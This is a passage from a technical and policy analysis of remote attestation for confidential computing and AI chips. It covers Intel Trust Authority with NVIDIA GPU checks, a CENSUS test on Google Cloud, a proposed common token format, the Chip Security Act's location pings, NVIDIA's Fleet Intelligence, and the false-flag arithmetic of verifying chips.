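Intel's example of a failed GPU shows how hard it can be to find the cause. Two GPUs report identical driver and VBIOS versions, but both versions match NVIDIA's reference files for the first GPU and neither matches for the second, with no explanation. The documentation also uses inconsistent terms for failure. NVIDIA lists the possible values as "success" and "fail", but the failed GPU in Intel's example has "comparison-fail", from NVIDIA's older format. A policy that rejected only "fail" would accept this GPU, so requiring "success" is safer.

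A combined token can also show a problem with the processor even when the GPUs pass. In Intel's sample from June 2026, every GPU passes but the processor platform is "OutOfDate". Several of Intel's sample policies check only the GPUs and would accept this machine. Intel describes most of these policies as fragments for customers to combine, but a customer could easily use one by itself.

The combined check needs both companies' services. If NVIDIA's is down, Trust Authority returns an error instead of a token, even if the processor's evidence is fine. If NVIDIA's is slow, the nonce may expire before the check finishes. Rao promised uptime of at least 99.95% for Intel's service, which allows about 4.4 hours of downtime a year. If NVIDIA's service had the same uptime and the two failed independently, the combined check would be unavailable for about 8.8 hours a year.

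Trust Authority can also use a local copy of NVIDIA's verifier instead of sending the GPU reports to NVIDIA's online verifier. This removes one source of delay, but the local verifier still gets its reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA.

### A test on Google Cloud

The Greek security company CENSUS tried to attest such a machine from end to end. In CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), its engineers used early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They checked the processor's evidence in two ways, through Trust Authority and by themselves with Intel's published certificates. They also tried to calculate the expected measurements independently:

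| Component | What CENSUS found |
|---|---|
| Operating system kernel | The engineers built an image from Ubuntu 24.04, calculated its measurement and got an exact match. |
| Firmware that starts the virtual machine | Google's own tool reproduced the measurement, but Google does not publish the source code. |
| Settings of that firmware | The engineers did not calculate this measurement, which is harder to predict. |
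| Intel's enclave that signs the evidence | They rebuilt it from source and got an exact match. |
| TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the virtual machine | Intel provided no way to rebuild it and check its measurement. |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA's service could check it. |
| GPU driver | The GPU's evidence does not prove that nobody has altered it. |

The basic checks worked, but Intel's combined request failed because of a compatibility problem on Google Cloud, so the engineers linked the two checks themselves. A server in the virtual machine created a certificate and put its hash into the processor's evidence. The client verified that evidence, then requested the GPU check over an encrypted connection that used the same certificate, which showed that the GPU result came from the virtual machine the client had just checked. The compatibility problem may no longer exist, as Intel's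 June 2026 documentation lists GPU attestation as supported on "certain" unnamed clouds.

According to CENSUS, the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver program that runs on the processor. This gap is easy to miss because NVIDIA's result includes a driver version. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted connection to the GPU while the GPU ran genuine firmware. The customer has to catch this through the processor's evidence, for example by measuring the whole system disk. The customer then has to keep reference values for its own software, which is the upkeep that verdict services are supposed to reduce.

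CENSUS also found that customers have to trust Intel whichever verifier they choose. Intel keeps a copy of the secret from which each processor's certification key derives, so it could sign altered evidence and any verifier would still accept the certificates as valid. CENSUS considers such forgery unlikely. Newer Android phones don't have this weakness, because their secret keys never leave the phone.

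During the tests, the engineers found a bug in Trust Authority and reported it to Intel. They describe it only as non-malicious, but they use it to argue that customers should compare each token with the evidence they submitted. They warn that customers who don't will end up trusting the online service when they meant to trust the hardware. The advice is sound, but following it requires understanding the raw evidence, and many customers use a verdict service because they lack that understanding.

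CENSUS also could not split a GPU between several customers, and the virtual machine crashed with a driver newer than the recommended one. CENSUS tested only one type of machine on one cloud before general release, so some of these problems may have been temporary. But the lack of source code and Intel's access to the keys are design choices that a software update alone might not change.

### A common format for results

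A customer who uses both Azure Attestation and Trust Authority must handle two kinds of token. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes one format for both. Its authors work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, and it covers TDX virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Azure. They published the first version in May 2026 and a revision in July. The draft is an IETF working document and has not become a standard.

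In the proposed format, the token has an overall status, a section for the processor, one for the virtual machine and one for each GPU. Each section separates what the device reported from what the verifier concluded. Another field shows whether the verifier has proof that the parts belong to the same machine, so that nobody can combine evidence from a sound processor with evidence from GPUs in another machine.

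The authors expect some relying parties to need several verifiers to meet different business or regulatory requirements. If these verifiers all used one format, the hospital could replace Trust Authority with another service without rewriting the code that reads the tokens. It could also compare two verifiers' results for the same machine.

But the verifiers would still use much of the same information:

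| Role | Processor and virtual machine | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies the attestation keys | Intel | NVIDIA |
| Supplies the reference values | Intel, and the cloud provider for the starting firmware | NVIDIA |
| Compares the evidence with them | Intel, the cloud provider, another company or the customer | NVIDIA's online service or its local verifier |
| Sets the policy | The customer, within the verifier's limits | The customer, within the verifier's limits |

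The proposed format makes it easier to change who does the work in the third row but doesn't affect the first two. If NVIDIA approved a flawed firmware version, every verifier that relied on NVIDIA's reference values would approve it too, so two matching verdicts would be weaker confirmation than they seem. A second verifier would mainly help catch the first one's mistakes or dishonesty.

Verifiers with a common format can also reach different conclusions. In the draft's sample token, the machine as a whole, its processor and its GPU all have the status "affirming", the draft's term for a good result. Yet the processor's section has the label "OutOfDate" and lists two security advisories, and the verifier found no reference values for the GPU's fuses (settings burned permanently into the chip) or for some of its firmware. This may just be a carelessly assembled example. But a verifier with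 a stricter policy could give the same machine a worse status, and a relying party that read only the overall status would not know why the two verifiers disagreed.

Kostal and colleagues chose to have the relying party send secrets only if every component passes. They also assume that nobody adds a GPU after the check and that GPUs don't share confidential data directly. The second assumption would suit eight GPUs that each analyse different scans, but not a large model spread across all eight if the GPUs exchanged data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them.

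### Attackers who can reach the machine

In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that obtained attestation keys from server processors. The vendors say an attacker with this kind of access to the hardware is outside their threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to resist.

This position is reasonable if the hospital rents from a large cloud provider and trusts the provider's physical security. It is much less reassuring when the party under suspicion owns the machine and can open it in private. As with the leaked phone keys, changing the verifier won't help, because evidence signed with a stolen key has a valid signature.

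A stolen processor key can also undermine the GPU check. In the system CENSUS built, the client trusts the connection to the GPU only on the basis of the processor's evidence. An attacker who can forge that evidence could pass along a genuine result from a sound GPU while sending the customer's data to a different machine.

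## AI chip proposals that would rest on a verdict

Governments want to know whether AI chips sold legally in one country have ended up in another. In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring some form of check on exported chips, and NVIDIA had just announced that some foreign customers would have to use its monitoring software. Researchers have proposed chips that go further and would prove what they had computed or block forbidden work.

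### The Chip Security Act

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can buy chips in a third country and ship them on. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) to detect such smuggling. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's page on the bill.

By December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to agree, did so on 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. Negotiators had not released the final wording, but Eastland's sources said the changes were minimal.

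Huizenga offered a version in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), that shows how the law might work. The Secretary of Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that companies send abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether somebody had illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. The Secretary could choose different mechanisms for different regions and buyers. The options include:

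- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic "attestations" by a US-headquartered company, or another organisation the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- "ping-based" location verification, in which a chip exchanges messages with trusted servers.

The company statements are not remote attestation, despite their name, because they include no proof from a device. Commerce could therefore satisfy the law with inspections and signed letters, without setting up a verdict service. Of the options, pings most resemble the phone and cloud checks.

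### What a ping can show

Suppose that a trusted server in Singapore sends a nonce to a chip in a nearby data centre. The chip signs the nonce with its attestation key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after $t$ milliseconds, the chip's distance from the server is at most

$$d_{\max} = \frac{300 \times t}{2}\ \text{km}.$$

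If a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km and can't be in China. The operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only if something closer to the server can sign with the chip's key.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that locating a chip by ping is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from China but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart. Even this accuracy requires careful timing, since an unexplained delay of 0.2 milliseconds adds nearly 20 miles to the possible distance. A ping also cannot show who is using a chip, so it would not reveal a Chinese developer renting one in Malaysia.

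This method can easily produce false rejections. A congested network or a long cable route can delay a compliant chip's reply so long that its timing no longer rules out a forbidden country. To get a false acceptance, a smuggler would normally need the chip's key. He could then ship the chip to China and leave a small computer in Singapore that uses the key to answer the pings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies key extraction as the main security issue with on-chip location checks.

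### What would follow a failed check

In the June version, the final rule "may include" a duty to inform the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The duty would apply whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted a chip, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), was firmer, with a rule that "includes" this duty.

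*US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) describes the bill as requiring chipmakers to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. The June wording could cover many more cases, because a chip with a broken network connection also fails to confirm its location. If nobody repaired the connection in time, Commerce could receive a report about a chip that had not moved.

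The two sides also disagree about what the bill would do to the chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would make the chips less secure. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. That overstates the June version. It says that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, which is weaker than forbidding the Secretary to require them.

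There is less dispute than before about whether companies could comply. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his statement from an interview in MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA had put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

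### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA first presented its fleet-monitoring software as "an opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help data-centre operators save power and find faulty GPUs. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software, by then called Fleet Intelligence. The software lets these companies show BIS auditors the identity and location of their chips.

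With Fleet Intelligence, the operator installs a program on each machine that sends the GPU's signed measurements to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. The operator sees a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. Because Intel Trust Authority uses the same verifier for GPUs, the cloud evidence applies to Fleet Intelligence directly, not just by analogy.

A "pass" doesn't establish where the GPU is. NVIDIA's technical introduction to the product does not explain how the company would check location. The dashboard groups machines by the site where the operator enrolled them, but NVIDIA may have only the operator's word for that site. NVIDIA also writes that the checks ensure firmware is "up to date", but a match with its reference values does not show this by itself.

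Attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence monitors chips from the previous generation, Hopper, but doesn't attest them. The H200, which Eastland describes as the most advanced NVIDIA chip that the US allowed into China, is a Hopper chip. The limit seems to come from Fleet Intelligence rather than the hardware, because CENSUS used NVIDIA's verifier on another Hopper chip in 2025.

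NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA has given no total for comparison and has not said when the requirement starts, which models it covers, or what happens to a company that declines. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no disclosed penalties. A neocloud cannot tell whether a failed check would lead to a phone call or the loss of its next shipment.

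At least one seller seems willing to accept this uncertainty. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the software if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. Export approval gives buyers a stronger reason to use the software than the fact that it is free or that it is formally a condition set by NVIDIA.

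### Chips that enforce rules

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* credits the idea of on-chip location attestation to two 2024 reports, one by Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security and one by Kulp and colleagues at RAND. Later proposals cover much more than location.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes "workload certificates", statements that a chip would sign about the work it had done. A certificate might confirm that a state trained a certain model with the code and data it had declared. Certificates would not reveal a secret cluster, because nobody would ask the chips there for them. To deal with secret clusters, the paper suggests tamper-proof chips that refuse to run forbidden work, but it warns of major technical challenges.

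*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting the AI chip and a second processor, called a guarantee processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor could verify claims about how the chip is used, such as how much computation went into training a model. It could also enforce rules written and updated by the chip's owner, a group of states or somebody in between, depending on the design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a version for location checks would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. In one design, an attempt to open the enclosure could make the chip destroy itself.

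| Proposal | What it would certify | Who would judge | Who would rely on it | What a failure could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pings under the Chip Security Act | Nobody has moved the chip to a forbidden destination | Not settled before Commerce writes its rule | Commerce | A report to BIS, after time for repairs |
| Fleet Intelligence | The GPU is genuine, its firmware matches, and it is at the stated site | NVIDIA | The operator and BIS auditors | NVIDIA has not said |
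| Workload certificates | A model or output came from the declared code and data | The state or body that checks the certificate | Other parties to an agreement | The claim stays unproven |
| Flexible guarantees | The chip meets a chosen rule, such as a limit on training | The guarantee processor | Whoever agreed to the rule | The chip refuses the work |

None of the research designs is ready. Ansari considers NVIDIA's H100 the most relevant existing product because its trusted execution environment is on the AI chip itself, but says attestation good enough for governance still needs research and development. Applying lessons from phone verdicts to any of these proposals is an inference.

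### How governed chips differ from phones

Google drew its sample for DROIDCCT from more than 2.5 billion devices. AI chips are far fewer and have far fewer owners. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. Tencent accounted for 150,000 of these, or about 17%. A regulator could know every large operator and phone one about a strange result, which Google can't do with phone owners. But a mistake about one operator's firmware could also make 150,000 chips fail attestation at once.

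Owners of modified phones usually rely on tools that others have published, but a state can pay for a laboratory, open chips in private and keep its method secret. If every chip has its own key, a state that wants to hide a cluster of 10,000 chips may have to extract 10,000 keys. At a hypothetical $10,000 per key, that would cost $100 million, which would stop most criminals but not necessarily a government.

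Inspectors can visit a data centre, and they don't have to examine every chip. Suppose that an operator declares 10,000 chips at a site but has secretly sold 500 of them. If an inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is about

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%.$$

If only ten chips are missing, the chance falls to about 6%. Inspections are therefore good at catching large diversions, while a remote check could direct inspectors to a few chips. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act calls only for "periodic" audits, which might let an operator prepare for the visit. In this example, an operator with several weeks' warning could borrow 500 chips. Rival states might find the right to visit at short notice harder to negotiate than the remote check.

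The vendor's interests also differ, because Google does not lose the sale of a phone when an app rejects it, but NVIDIA could lose a large customer by reporting missing chips. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major NVIDIA customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce put it on a list of restricted companies in November 2026. A vendor that judged such a customer would have conflicting motives, neither of which reliably leads to accurate verdicts. It would have a reason to be lenient to keep the customer, and a reason to be strict because each smuggling scandal makes Congress more likely to restrict its sales.

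Commerce also has competing aims. In the June version, the Secretary could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and some further conditions held. Moving the decision from NVIDIA to the government would reduce one conflict of interest but leave others.

Phones may be a poor guide to data centres. Phone makers stop issuing updates, and phone owners can't easily get help from Google. Large GPU operators have engineers, support contracts and direct contact with NVIDIA, so many of the failures seen on phones might never happen to them, or might last an hour instead of a week.

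This is a good argument against applying figures from phones to AI chips. Google's estimate that 14.5% of strong labels would disappear in 2025 cannot be used to predict how many GPUs would fail a check. But several of the same problems occurred in clouds run by professionals. A well-run server's Intel label can change to "OutOfDate" overnight, and Azure's customers can misread a token as easily as a bank can misread a Play Integrity label. These problems arise because one party defines the verdict and another acts on it, which would also be true of most chip proposals. The phone evidence is a much weaker guide to how a determined state would attack the check, since phone makers did not design their checks with inspectors or treaties in mind.

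### When most flagged chips are innocent

Suppose that a regulator checks 100,000 chips, and that operators have illegally moved ten of them. The check catches 90% of violators and wrongly fails 0.1% of the other chips. The number of chips it flags is

$$(10 \times 0.9) + (99{,}990 \times 0.001) \approx 9 + 100 = 109.$$

Only nine of the 109 flagged chips, or about 8%, are violators. Most flags are false because violators are so rare, though a regulator who heard that the check wrongly flags only one sound chip in a thousand might expect nearly every flag to be right. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were violators, the same check would flag 900 of them and 99 sound chips, so 90% of its flags would be right.

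The regulator could test the 109 chips again before acting. The table compares the results of a second test with those of an appeal. It assumes that the second test has the same error rates as the first, and that the appeal clears 95% of the sound chips but also mistakenly clears 10% of the violators.

| What the regulator does | Violators still flagged | Sound chips still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
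|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the first check | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Adds a second check with unrelated errors | 8.1 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Adds a second check that repeats half of the false rejections | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| Hears an appeal for every flagged chip | 8.1 | 5 | 62% |

The second check is useful only if it can be right when the first one is wrong. If 50 sound chips failed because NVIDIA had not yet published reference values for their new firmware, another verifier that relied on the same values would reject them again. An inspector who looked at the serial numbers would clear all of them, perhaps in one visit if they belonged to one operator.

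Each extra step also lets some violators through. The first check misses one of the ten, and the second misses another 0.9 on average. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm one diverted chip can do. Ten missing GPUs out of 100,000 would matter little to a limit on very large training runs, but they might be the first sign that someone had found a way to copy keys.

Checking more often makes false flags pile up. Fleet Intelligence can check GPUs daily. If each sound chip had an independent 0.1% chance of failing each day, then over 30 days the share that failed at least once would be

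$$1 - 0.999^{30} \approx 3\%,$$

or nearly 3,000 chips. The regulator could ignore single failures and act only after three in a row, which would remove almost all of these random errors. It would not help a chip that failed every day because of an expired certificate.

The regulator can also compare operators. A company with 5,000 sound chips should have about five false flags in one round of checks. If it has 60, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the company has either smuggled chips or had a fault, such as a bad update, that affected many of them at once. The verdicts alone can't distinguish between the two, but that many flags is a good reason for the regulator to visit.

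The harm from the 100 false flags depends on the response to them. If each flag leads to a letter, the operators lose some staff time. If it shuts down the chip, they lose computing capacity until somebody corrects the mistake. If a tamper sensor with the same error rate made chips destroy themselves, the operators would permanently lose 100 sound chips. A consequence that severe would need a far lower rate of false rejections.

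All the rates here are invented, and no real ones for governed chips appear to be public. The June version of the bill would require the first mechanisms within one year, but would give Commerce up to two years to assess how reliable stronger mechanisms are and what it would cost to defeat them at scale. Commerce could therefore start acting on failed checks before it had good estimates of how often they were wrong, unless it ran a trial first.

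### Rules for a chip verdict service

Export-control officials mainly worry that a diverted chip will pass the check, while operators mainly worry about losing the use of a sound one. The phone and cloud cases suggest several rules that might satisfy both, although nobody has tested them on governed chips.

Both could accept published rules if the check does not rely on secrecy. Google hid SafetyNet's tests because attackers could imitate whatever the tests checked for. A ping relies on the speed of light and a secret key, so a smuggler gains little by learning that Commerce requires a reply within 4 milliseconds. The official could publish the property being checked, the threshold and the meaning of a missing reply, while keeping the inspectors' next destination secret. The June version would partly achieve this by requiring Commerce to seek public comments on its rules.

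Several verifiers would protect the operator from one company's mistake, but the official would worry that a violator needs to fool only one of them. A majority vote deals with both concerns if the verifiers' errors are independent. With three verifiers as accurate as the one in the example, and a rule that a chip fails if at least two reject it, the vote would catch

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 97.2\%$$

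of violators, compared with 90% for one verifier. It would wrongly fail about three sound chips in a million, so fewer than one in the whole fleet. Separate organisations could run ping servers on different networks and get fairly independent timings. They could not get independent results about firmware if they all used NVIDIA's reference values, or about identity if somebody had stolen the chip's key. In a treaty between two rivals there may be no third verifier that both trust, and a split result would have to go to inspectors.

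The operator would want notice before a definition changes, as one did for Android phones in 2025. The official would not want to wait five months to act after learning of a flaw that smugglers were already using. One compromise is to warn operators and step up inspections immediately, but delay penalties until the notice period ends. The service could also put a year in each label's name, which would have kept the 2025 change from surprising some Play Integrity users. A contract that required "location confirmed, 2027 rules" would keep its meaning when the 2028 rules arrived.

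A grace period is harder to set. Play Integrity had an incident that lasted 15 days, but a smuggler could fly a chip across a border in one, so the service could not safely allow 15 days to every chip that stopped reporting. It could instead vary the period by cause. If the verifier's own servers failed, every operator would get more time. If the servers were working and one site stopped reporting, the operator might have 48 hours to restore the connection or admit an inspector. A state might attack the servers to get the longer period, so the official would want some random inspections during outages too.

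Revoking one chip at a time should suit both sides better than revoking a key that many devices share. NVIDIA's results already identify individual GPUs, and operators that use Fleet Intelligence disclose those identities to auditors, so the privacy argument for shared keys is weaker than it was for phones. Simultaneous replies using the same key from two distant places would show that the key had been copied. As with phones, though, revoking individual chips would do little about a flaw that affects a whole chip model. Rival states might also refuse to let each other track individual chips, since the identifiers would show how many chips each state had and when the chips moved.

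Appeals are much more practical for governed chips than for phones. A 0.1% false rejection rate among 2.5 billion phones would mean 2.5 million possible appeals, compared with 100 in the example. The official would want a deadline, because a smuggler could use a long appeal to hide the evidence. The operator would want somebody other than NVIDIA to decide, since NVIDIA might have made the mistake, although its engineers would often have to explain it. The June version allows time to verify or repair a mechanism, which would give operators a chance to correct some errors before a report reaches Commerce. If a chip's location is disputed, the best evidence would usually come from an inspector examining the chip in person, reading its serial number and watching it sign a new nonce.
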